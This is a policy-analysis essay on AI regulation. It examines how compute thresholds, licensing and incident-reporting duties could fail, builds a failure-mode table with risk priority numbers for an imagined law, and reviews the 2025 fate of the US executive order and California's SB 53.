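The formula assumes smooth progress, but progress can jump when someone invents a new kind of model. It also describes how much compute a capability needs, not how dangerous the capability is. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of efficiency growth as an upper limit on how fast regulators would need to lower a threshold. If defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, or if society learns to cope with a given capability, the right threshold could fall more slowly, stay the same, or rise.

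Demand for efficiency is strongest among developers who cannot buy more compute. Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* lists start-ups, academics and the Chinese companies that US export controls cut off from the best chips, and notes that many of their methods are public. Some developers may also keep a model below the threshold to avoid the duties, though Heim and Koessler point out that, with the same algorithms, less compute generally means a less capable model.

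Rising budgets have the opposite effect. The compute that developers used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold catches more models each year. In 2017 only two models had used more than 10^23 operations, but by the time of the Institute for Law & AI's article more than 200 had. Cheaper chips also let smaller developers cross the threshold with models that may no longer be remarkable.

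The threshold for biological models was an early example of the effect. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the US order's threshold of 10^23 operations. In a July 2024 critique of thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote that such models did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones.

Lowering the threshold to keep catching the same capability would therefore catch ever smaller developers too, the problem that Altman's licensing proposal had already raised. The threshold should fall if its purpose is to track a known dangerous ability as it spreads, but rise with the largest models if its purpose is to find new dangerous abilities when they first appear. Transformer recommends the second approach, in which regulators would test every model above GPT-4's level and raise the threshold if the next generation turned out to be harmless.

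A single compute threshold cannot keep pace with the largest models and also keep catching a fixed capability for long. Suppose a law set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model, an option Heim and Koessler mention. If that compute grows fourfold a year, so does the threshold. Meanwhile, at g = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year. A capability that needs exactly the threshold amount today would need only a twelfth of the new threshold a year later.

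### Capability from outside the count

The formula covers only gains in training. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples, giving it software tools or prompting it better. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. If a new method is equivalent to multiplying training compute by b, the compute needed for the capability becomes C / (b × g^t). With g = 3, the tenfold fall takes less than eight months instead of 2.1 years if b = 5, and happens immediately if b = 20.

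This overstates the problem in one respect, because a regulator who chose 10^25 after looking at finished products such as ChatGPT had already allowed for the enhancements known at the time. Only later improvements make the threshold less accurate, and Heim and Koessler suggest setting it about ten times lower to leave room for them. They expect the gains to be too limited for an enhanced small model to catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute.

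In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model uses more compute each time someone runs it, and a law that counts only training compute misses this. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the extra compute might make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. The effect has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level could probably make little use of 100,000 times more compute per answer. But counting this compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. In response to o1, Transformer suggested that a law could count more kinds of compute or cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it admitted that the second option was "a bit of a fudge".

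A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Much of the small model's ability then comes from the stronger model's training run, which is not included in the small model's compute total. One of the EU Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, counts the operations used to generate artificial training data but does not mention those used to train the model that generated it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closes part of this gap. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that it extends to models distilled from models above its threshold.

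Even for training alone, lawmakers and researchers disagreed about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to that total and, in the largest case they knew of for a general model, about 14 per cent. The EU recital counts everything that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning. A model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 14 per cent more for fine-tuning would total about 1.03 × 10^25, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold by the EU's method but not by Heim and Koessler's. SB 1047 treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

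Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little, because total compute was growing about fourfold a year and a model near the threshold would soon have successors far above it. That was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it becomes less so as developers move compute from the first training run to later stages, as seemed possible after o1.

Hooker found more cases that the laws left open. Some models consist of several specialist networks, only a few of which work on any one question, and neither law specified whether to count the compute used to train all of them. Hooker would count it all. Many developers publish a model after its first stage of training and others train it further, so no single company may know the total compute used. Products also often chain together several models that would each fall below the threshold.

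### Hooker's critique and the replies

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues more broadly that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Almost no model in use was above either threshold, so the rules ignored present harms in favour of future ones. Two models with equal compute also fall into the same category even if one has had thorough safety training and the other none. Hooker ran the research lab of Cohere, which had a commercial interest in how governments regulated models, but the argument should be judged on its evidence.

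Part of that evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Over two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. Some small models easily beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outscored BLOOM, which had 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they look, because the threshold counts operations rather than parameters, and a small model trained on a great deal of data can use a lot of compute. They also compare newer models with older ones, which shows that efficiency is rising. Transformer replied that, at any given time, the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

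Hooker's point about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They are much less useful for predicting when a particular ability, such as planning a cyberattack, will appear, and researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. Legislators therefore have little evidence for setting a threshold just below the point where some danger begins. Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think Hooker's essay neglects the purpose of a threshold. They see it as a filter, which can select the models worth examining even if no one knows where danger starts.

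The two sides are in effect writing different function sentences for the same clause. A compute threshold fails if its function is to bring every model able to cause a catastrophe into scope, and Heim and Koessler would agree, but in 2024 it did fairly well at identifying which models the regulator should examine first. The two sides still disagree about how much harm the models it misses would cause, and whether officials who have a filter will look at anything outside it.

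Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The European Union defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60 per cent of the median, so the line moves as incomes do. Fixed limits work well for quantities that hardly change, such as birth weight, but badly for training compute. A relative threshold would need no amendments and would give the regulator a steady number of cases to learn from.

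It would also select that number of models each year, whether none or half of them were dangerous. A developer planning a training run would not know whether its model would rank in the top tenth, particularly if the index included test scores available only after training. This would remove the advance notice that made compute attractive.

### Laws whose measures stopped working

Lawyers had met the problem before. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes laws that rely on a proxy and fail when the proxy no longer serves the law's purpose. A proxy can be worth having even if it matches that purpose poorly. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. But new technology can make the match worse, so that the law covers too much, too little,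 or both.

In 1992 the US Congress tried to settle a dispute over home copying of music by charging royalties on digital recorders. It expected digital tape to become the standard and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the law's definition. Music soon moved to computers. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but followed the text. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, defining driverless cars so broadly that its law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal and replace the law.

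The closest precedent for compute thresholds is the US export control on supercomputers, which also counted operations. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine able to perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million, a 436-fold increase in nine years and close to a doubling every year. The government kept the measure until 2006, even though by the late 1990s buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, which made any limit on single machines ineffective.

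The comparison is imperfect. The export limit measured how fast a machine ran, and its main problem before clusters was that it caught too much, so raising it was plainly the right response. A training threshold can catch too many models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. Clusters are still a useful warning, because officials repeatedly updated the export limit and it stopped helping once buyers could get the same power from clusters, which it did not cover. Distillation and longer reasoning could make training compute thresholds ineffective in the same way.

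### Changing the number

All three measures were drafted with the expectation that their thresholds would become outdated, and each includes a way to change them. These clauses would belong in the existing-control column of a failure table. Their usefulness depends on who can change the thresholds, how long a change takes, and whether those people are required to review them.

In the United States, the 10^26 threshold was provisional. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models had to be reported, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Heim and Koessler thought the threshold needed checking at least every couple of months. American rulemaking takes longer than that, because an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and waits 30 days after publishing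 the final rule before it takes effect. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and President Trump revoked the order before the department had finalised the rule.

Agencies can move faster when they choose to. In October 2022 the same department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with modified chips that complied. The department did not extend the controls to the new chips until a year later, but it then waived the usual wait, so the change took effect within a week of the announcement.

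In Europe, the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts on its own under powers the statute gives it. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

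The clause is unclear enough that the Commission could cite it to justify either raising or lowering the threshold. It mentions algorithmic improvements, which suggest lowering the threshold. It also mentions increased hardware efficiency, which Heim and Koessler think may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold without making a model at the threshold any more dangerous. Its reference to "the state of the art" could mean raising the threshold as the largest models grow.

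SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its compute figures by regulation. California's later law, SB 53, keeps the 10^26 threshold but gives no agency that power. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

The last column uses the efficiency formula to show how far the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall during each delay if g is 3.

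| Rule | Who can change the line | Delay | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Over 10 months from the order to a first proposal | 2.6-fold |
| EU AI Act | Commission, by delegated act | 3 to 6 months for objections, after drafting | 1.3- to 1.7-fold |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature, after a recommendation | 15 months from signature to the first review deadline, then a bill | 4-fold |

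None of these delays alone would make a threshold useless if somebody started the process in time, but the longer delay comes before anyone starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies, which found that they were more likely to review their rules when a law set a clear interval. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold "when necessary" but sets no date, so the Commission can leave it unchanged for years without missing a deadline. California's department has a yearly deadline but no power to change the threshold.

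One proposal would avoid most of these steps by defining the threshold in "effective compute", such as 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. The threshold in actual operations would then fall automatically as algorithms improved. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now, because researchers have not agreed which performance test to use for the conversion, and companies hold most of the information needed to calculate it. The proposal would also keep the threshold tied to a level of capability even if that level turned out to be harmless.

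## The table as it could have been written at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, supporters and critics of thresholds, licences and reporting duties had published most of what an analyst would need for a failure table. This section uses that material to build one for an imagined law that combines real measures and proposals from 2023 and 2024.

The law covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold used in the US executive order and in California's vetoed bill. A new agency may change the threshold by regulation, but the law sets no date for reviewing it. A developer needs the agency's licence before it releases a covered model. The agency has 90 days to decide and can revoke a licence. Its staff may not have a financial interest in any developer. Developers must also notify the agency before a training run and report serious incidents within two weeks,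 or pay a fine.

### A rule against hindsight

Anyone writing the table today knows what happened to the real rules in 2025 and 2026, and will be tempted to add a row for every surprise. To limit this, the table includes a failure only if a document dated before 2025 describes it, and each row cites that document.

The rule excludes some good material. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses several of these failures at length, but it mentions President Trump's revocation of the executive order, so its text is too late to support a row. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has an undated *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which qualifies because Cohere cited it in July 2024.

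Nine of the twelve rows rest on research about AI rules. The evidence for the other three is of a different kind:

- For an agency that will not revoke a licence, the precedent is the FAA, which let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. The House transportation committee described that decision in 2020.
- For reports that nobody files, it is the US clinical trials, most of which, in one sample, broke the rules on reporting results.
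- For a government that withdraws a duty, it is the Republican Party's election platform of July 2024, which promised to repeal the executive order.

The rule doesn't fully remove hindsight bias. People published many warnings before 2025, and an author who knows the outcome can pick the ones that came true. The ratings are open to the same bias, so all of them are illustrative.

### The twelve rows

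| Part of the law | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | Who described it before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Better algorithms overtake the number | A given capability needs less compute each year | A dangerous model stays below the line and nobody examines it | The agency may lower the number | Heim and Koessler |
| Threshold | A model gains ability outside the counted run | People add tools, prompts or fine-tuning later | A model below the line becomes dangerous and nobody examines it | None | Davidson and colleagues |
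| Threshold | A developer miscounts compute | The law does not define which operations count | A model slightly above the line escapes | Voluntary counting principles | Cohere |
| Threshold | The agency leaves the number unchanged | Nobody has to review it by any date | Dangerous models below an outdated line go unexamined | None | Heim and Koessler |
| Threshold | The number catches too many models | Budgets grow and chips get cheaper | Staff spend their time on harmless models | The agency may raise the number | Cohere |
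| Licence | The agency cannot judge the evidence | Companies outbid it for experts | It licenses a dangerous model | None | Guha and colleagues |
| Licence | The agency relies on the applicant | Only the applicant's staff understand the model | The applicant's mistakes pass into the licence | Ban on financial interests | Anderljung and colleagues |
| Licence | The agency decides too slowly | Too few reviewers and too many steps | Useful models wait | 90-day deadline | *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) |
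| Licence | The agency will not revoke a licence | Hospitals and firms depend on the model | A model that officials know to be dangerous stays in use | The power to revoke | House transportation committee, 2020 (aircraft) |
| Report | A developer does not file | Filing costs more than the fine it expects | The agency lacks a fact about a model it has licensed | Fines | Clinical-trial figures, 2020 (medicine) |
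| Report | The agency does not act on a report | No office has clear authority over the problem | The danger continues and nobody examines it | None | Guha and colleagues |
| Report | The government withdraws the duty | A new government opposes it | The agency stops hearing about incidents with any model | Repeal needs a vote in the legislature | Republican Party platform, 2024 |

The row on unused reports comes from a passage in which Guha and colleagues recommend incident reporting. The agency that received the reports could pass each one to the existing regulator responsible for it, or identify gaps when reports "fall between existing authorities". But until those gaps were filled, nobody would be responsible for acting on the reports that fell into them.

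*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the full article behind the same team's policy brief, supports the row on slow decisions. It considers requiring other agencies to consult a central office of AI experts. The office would help with the shortage of expertise, but compulsory consultation could slow regulation of a field that already moves too fast for government.

### What the count leaves out

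Two of the threshold rows depend on measurements that need some explanation. The evidence that models gain ability outside the counted run comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that people apply to a finished model, such as teaching it to use a calculator, showing it a few solved examples, or generating many answers and choosing the best. To compare these techniques, they defined a "compute-equivalent gain", which works as follows:

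1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score on a test.
2. Apply the technique to the model and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one of their cases, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use tools such as a search engine and a calculator. This took about 0.1 per cent of the compute already used for training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times more training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the study had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

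Under the imagined law, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be well out of scope. A technique with a gain of 5 could give it the test score of an unimproved model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, the original training would cost about $14 million. The fine-tuning would cost less than $140,000, which many people other than the developer could afford.

The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' published results, and they have little confidence in any single figure. A gain on one test is also narrower than the gain from more training, which tends to improve a model at everything. Still, a narrow gain matters if the ability is dangerous. They therefore suggest a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one known to be hazardous.

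At the end of 2024, the closest thing to a control against miscounted compute was the Frontier Model Forum's brief. Under its principles, developers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, but leave out operations repeated only to save memory and those spent on versions of the model they later discarded. They may calculate the total from the model's design or, more crudely, by multiplying the number of days their chips ran by the chips' peak speed. Approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent are acceptable.

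These conventions are sensible, but one of them could let a developer avoid the threshold. The Forum recommends counting models separately unless the developer has trained them together at some stage. Guha and colleagues had already pointed out that a developer might train several models below a threshold and combine their outputs. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and used together to answer questions would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but under the Forum's principle neither would reach a threshold of 10^26. The principles are also voluntary, and the companies that wrote them are among those the threshold would regulate.

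### How two rows got their ratings

Engineers usually label each number on the three scales with a word or short phrase. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a paper that uses a version of FMEA to make exams fairer, reproduces a typical set of labels. Occurrence runs from "almost never" (1) to "almost certain" (10). Detection runs from "almost certain" that someone will notice the failure (1) to "almost impossible" (10). Severity runs from no effect (1) to "hazardous" (10), although the list puts "extreme" at 8 and "serious" at 9, which many readers would reverse.

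These words need more definite meanings before anyone can apply them to a law. For the imagined law, severity 9 means that a dangerous model is in use with the agency's approval. At 8, a dangerous model is in use and the agency is not examining it. At 7, the agency knows about the model but lacks an important fact about it, and at 6 it examines a slightly wrong set of models. Ratings of 5 and 4 are for delay and wasted effort. Occurrence covers the law's first three years. Detection is how hard it is, given the existing control, to notice the failure in time to prevent its effect.

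In one row, better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. To rate severity, the analyst assumes that a developer has done this. The rating is 8 because the agency isn't examining the model. It isn't 9 because nobody is trusting the model on the basis of a licence.

The analyst can base the occurrence rating on the estimates of algorithmic progress available in 2024. At the slowest estimated rate, about 1.7-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold in three years. At threefold a year, it falls 27-fold. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the law passed would take about 2 × 10^25 three years later. The analyst rates occurrence 9 rather than 10 because progress may not be smooth and somebody still has to train the model.

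The existing control is the agency's power to lower the threshold. The agency has a good chance of noticing when it should do so, because researchers publish better methods and developers advertise small models that match larger ones. But Heim and Koessler note that only a few papers have measured algorithmic efficiency, and a published trend does not show which model is dangerous. A rating of 3, which means a high chance of noticing, seems fair. The RPN is 8 × 9 × 3 = 216.

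The row on revocation covers the case where the agency licenses a dangerous model, learns of the danger and leaves the licence in place. People go on using the model with official approval, so severity is 9. Occurrence is harder to judge. The FAA's conduct after the first 737 MAX crash, and the reluctance of US officials to fine the sponsors of clinical trials, suggest that an agency would often hesitate to revoke a licence. But the agency might license only a few models in three years, so the decision might rarely arise. The analyst therefore rates occurrence 4, or "slight".

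The control is the power to revoke, and its failure is hard to detect because an agency that would never use the power looks the same as one that would until a case arises. If officials kept declining to impose small fines, that would give some indication that they wouldn't revoke either, so the analyst scores detection at 6 rather than 9. The RPN is 9 × 4 × 6 = 216.

### Ranked by RPN

The same reasoning, done more briefly, gives ratings for the other ten rows.

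| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability gained outside the counted run | 8 | 8 | 7 | 448 | Lower the number tenfold as a safety buffer | Agency's rule-making unit |
| Agency relies on the applicant | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 | Have an outside laboratory repeat some of the applicant's tests | Head of licensing |
| Agency cannot judge the evidence | 9 | 7 | 6 | 378 | Pay for auditors whom the agency supervises | Finance ministry |
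| Report not filed | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 | Compare reports with data centres' records | Enforcement unit |
| Miscounted compute | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 | Make one counting method compulsory | Agency's rule-making unit |
| Report not acted on | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 | Give each report to a named official who must reply within 30 days | Incident desk |
| Algorithms overtake the number | 8 | 9 | 3 | 216 | Compare the best models below the line with licensed ones every two months | Technical unit |
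| Agency will not revoke | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 | Publish in advance the findings that would lead to suspension | Head of the agency |
| Number left unchanged | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 | Write a review date into the law | Legislature |
| Agency decides too slowly | 5 | 7 | 2 | 70 | List the updates that need no new licence | Head of licensing |
| Too many models caught | 4 | 8 | 2 | 64 | Release developers who show that a model is harmless | Technical unit |
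| Duty withdrawn | 8 | 3 | 1 | 24 | Have regional governments adopt the same duty | Regional legislatures |

Some of the actions have support in the literature. Making the comparison every two months follows Heim and Koessler's advice on how often to check a threshold, and Guha and colleagues recommend that governments supervise outside auditors instead of auditing AI systems directly. *Certified Safe* goes further and recommends delaying licensing itself until governments have seriously pursued seven steps it lists as necessary for approval regulation to work for frontier AI.

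The top of the list is plausible, but the entries further down are more doubtful. Few people in 2024 would have been surprised to see capability gained after training and dependence on the applicant near the top. An agency short of experts also belongs there, since fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States were choosing government jobs. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, warned that such gaps could make regulation counterproductive.

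### Two risks with the same number

The overtaken threshold and the agency that will not revoke a licence both score 216, so the RPN ranks them equally, but the risks are quite different. The threshold will almost certainly go out of date, but this will happen gradually and in public, and the agency can correct it by setting a new number. The agency is unlikely to refuse to revoke a licence, but if it did, people would be left relying on a model that officials know to be dangerous, even though the law already lets those officials revoke the licence.

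Thirteen combinations of ratings give 216. One is 3 × 8 × 9, a failure of only slight severity that happens often and is very hard to notice.

Such ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs. No RPN is a multiple of 11 or falls between 900 and 1,000. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. These points come from the engineer Bowles, whose *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* sets out Bowles's criticisms.

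The more basic objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying the ratings assumes that it is twice as bad and that the step from 8 to 9 equals the step from 3 to 4. Nobody has shown either. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, compares this with dividing 60 degrees Fahrenheit by 80, where the result is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

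The two rows tied at 216 show that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Suppose another team agrees with every judgement in the table but labels the worst severity 10 instead of 9. No row already has a 10, so the order of the failures by severity does not change, but the refusal to revoke now scores 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 and ranks above the overtaken threshold. If the team instead keeps the severity labels and labels the highest occurrence 10, the overtaken threshold scores 8 × 10 × 3 = 240 and ranks above the refusal to revoke. The facts and the order of the judgements are the same in both cases.

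Multiplying the three ratings also determines how much a point on one scale counts relative to a point on another, though nobody chose those weights. For the overtaken threshold, one more point of detection adds 72 to the RPN and one more point of occurrence adds only 24. For the refusal to revoke, the increases are 36 and 54. If the analyst had rated the overtaken threshold 4 for detection instead of 3, it would have moved from joint seventh to fourth. Bowles argued that comparing RPNs makes little sense unless the analyst can state, in terms of cost, how much a reduction on one scale is worth on another. A car company may be able to do this from its warranty claims, but an analyst of the imagined law has no such data.

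The RPN does worst with the bottom row, withdrawal of the reporting duty. A government has to withdraw the duty publicly, so detection is 1 and the RPN is 24. Even if an analyst were certain of repeal, the RPN would be only 8 × 10 × 1 = 80, tenth out of twelve rows. A low detection rating makes sense when the person who notices a problem can fix it, as with a smoke alarm's low battery, but an agency that learns of a repeal bill cannot do anything comparable.

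### Severity first

Wheeler's alternative to multiplying the ratings is to write them side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection, and sort the codes from high to low. This uses only the order of the ratings, which is the only information they contain. Wheeler prefers five-point scales, but the code works here because every rating is a single digit.

| Failure mode | Code | Place by severity first | Place by RPN |
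|---|---|---|---|
| Agency cannot judge the evidence | 976 | 1 | 3 |
| Agency relies on the applicant | 968 | 2 | 2 |
| Agency will not revoke | 946 | 3 | 7= |
| Algorithms overtake the number | 893 | 4 | 7= |
| Ability gained outside the counted run | 887 | 5 | 1 |
| Number left unchanged | 872 | 6 | 9 |
| Report not acted on | 847 | 7 | 6 |
| Duty withdrawn | 831 | 8 | 12 |
| Report not filed | 758 | 9 | 4 |
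| Miscounted compute | 658 | 10 | 5 |
| Agency decides too slowly | 572 | 11 | 10 |
| Too many models caught | 482 | 12 | 11 |

Three licensing failures now take the first three places, because each ends with a dangerous model in use under an official licence. Of the three, the refusal to revoke a licence rises the most. Relabelling the scales no longer changes the ranking, as long as the labels stay in the same order.

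Missing reports and miscounted compute drop the most in the ranking, since they had ranked high mainly because they are hard to detect. Lowering them may be a mistake, because a false or missing report could conceal a much worse problem from the agency.

Severity-first ranking also has a weakness, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Wheeler's column. It puts 811 above 799, so a failure that almost never happens and everyone would notice ranks above a slightly milder one that happens constantly and nobody can see. In the imagined law, the withdrawn duty (831) comes above the missing report (758) for this reason. The ranking also depends heavily on the severity scores. If the analyst had given the withdrawn duty a severity of 9, it would have come fourth instead of eighth. The argument over priorities then becomes one about how bad each outcome would be, which is at least a question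 legislators can understand and answer.

### What the columns of words are for

Wheeler called RPNs "utter and complete nonsense" and, in a reply beneath the column, wrote that he never uses FMEAs. But he thought working through one before production, when nobody has data yet, can reveal something the designers overlooked, which is better than doing nothing. A new law that nobody has tried to enforce is in much the same position.

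Even without the numbers, the table shows who should do what about each failure. The policy papers of 2023 and 2024 recommended many of the same actions, but often addressed them to "policymakers" in general. The owner column has to name a specific body. For example, the finance ministry has to pay for the auditors, and only the legislature can add a review date. The agency cannot own the last row, because no official can forbid a legislature from repealing its own law.

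The existing-control column is useful mainly where it is empty. Four of the twelve rows have no control:

- The law makes developers send reports, but it does not require anybody to read them.
- It lets the agency change the threshold, but never requires a review.
- It creates an agency that must judge safety evidence without ensuring that it can hire people able to do so.
- It covers what a developer does before release and ignores what others do to the model later.

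A drafter could close each of the first two gaps with one sentence. Fixing the shortage of experts would require money and time, and closing the last gap would require a different kind of rule.

A filled cell is weaker evidence than an empty one, as the FAA's oversight of Boeing showed. In three rows the control is only a power to lower the threshold, raise it or revoke a licence, which the agency may decide not to use. In a fourth, it is a set of principles that developers may ignore. An analyst who wrote "may" beside these four rows would have had a list of where the law depended on somebody's willingness to act.

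## 2025: reporting duties repealed, narrowed or ignored

The lowest-scoring failure in the 2024 table was a government withdrawing its reporting duty. This happened in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that required reports on large training runs. In September, California enacted its own reporting duty, after legislators had cut several stronger provisions from the bill. In December, state auditors found that New York City had barely enforced a disclosure law that had applied to employers since 2023.

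### From an event to a response

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a powerful model. For a reporting duty to do any good, five things have to happen:

1. The theft meets the law's definition of an incident.
2. The developer notices it.
3. The developer files a report.
4. An official reads the report and understands it.
5. An official with the power to respond does so, for example by warning other developers.

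Any of these steps can fail. Legislators may have defined an incident so narrowly that the theft does not count. The developer may not monitor its systems well enough to notice the theft, in which case a deadline that runs from discovery never starts. A developer that does notice may convince itself that the law does not apply, or decide that a fine would do less damage than the publicity. If it files a report, the staff who receive it may not be able to judge it. Officials who can judge it may lack the power to respond, or may have that power but no duty to use it.

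If each of the five steps works 80 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the authorities respond to about a third of events (0.8^5). Perfecting any one step, such as filing, would raise that only to 41 per cent (0.8^4). In practice the failures probably cluster, because a company that monitors its systems badly is also likely to file late. The overall rate would then be higher than a third, but the missing reports would come mostly from the careless companies that officials most need to hear about.

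An authority that receives no reports also cannot tell whether nothing has happened or whether the process has broken down.

### One signature

The US government had a partial answer to that problem. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to collect the required reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defence (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024). The department began with a compulsory survey. Major AI developers and computing providers had already sent their first answers when it proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 (Wilson Sonsini, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*).

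The proposed rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they trained a model or acquired a computing cluster above set sizes. A covered company with nothing to report would have had to affirm that, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws. A missing letter would then have been a warning, and a company hiding a training run would have had to make a false statement instead of staying silent. This requirement would have helped only with companies the department already knew about.

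The Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the rule for the Commerce Department, called the information "vital" for ensuring that AI was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. But the reporting duty rested on an executive order, a president's instruction to agencies that the next president can cancel without Congress. Trump did so four months after the department proposed the rule. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the department no longer had instructions to use it for this purpose.

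If the department had finished the rule first, the new administration would normally have needed another round of rulemaking, or a vote in Congress, to remove it. The imagined 2024 law was better protected because only the legislature could repeal it. An analyst filling in the same row for the real federal duty would have had to leave the existing-control cell empty.

### What California left out

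SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047, became law on 29 September 2025. It followed much of the advice of Bommasani and colleagues on public disclosure and incident reporting, but it does not replace the federal duty, because developers do not have to tell the state before they start a training run.

California's SB 53 covers two groups of developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than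 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The office or the attorney general "may transmit" reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The act does not empower the office to order a developer to change or withdraw a model, so any such order depends on another body being willing and able to issue it.

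The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding yearly outside audits to the bill to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By 11 September, when the committee analysed the bill again, legislators had removed the audits and narrowed much of the rest of the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

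| | Before the September amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Models whose incidents developers must report | All of a covered developer's foundation models | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
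| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
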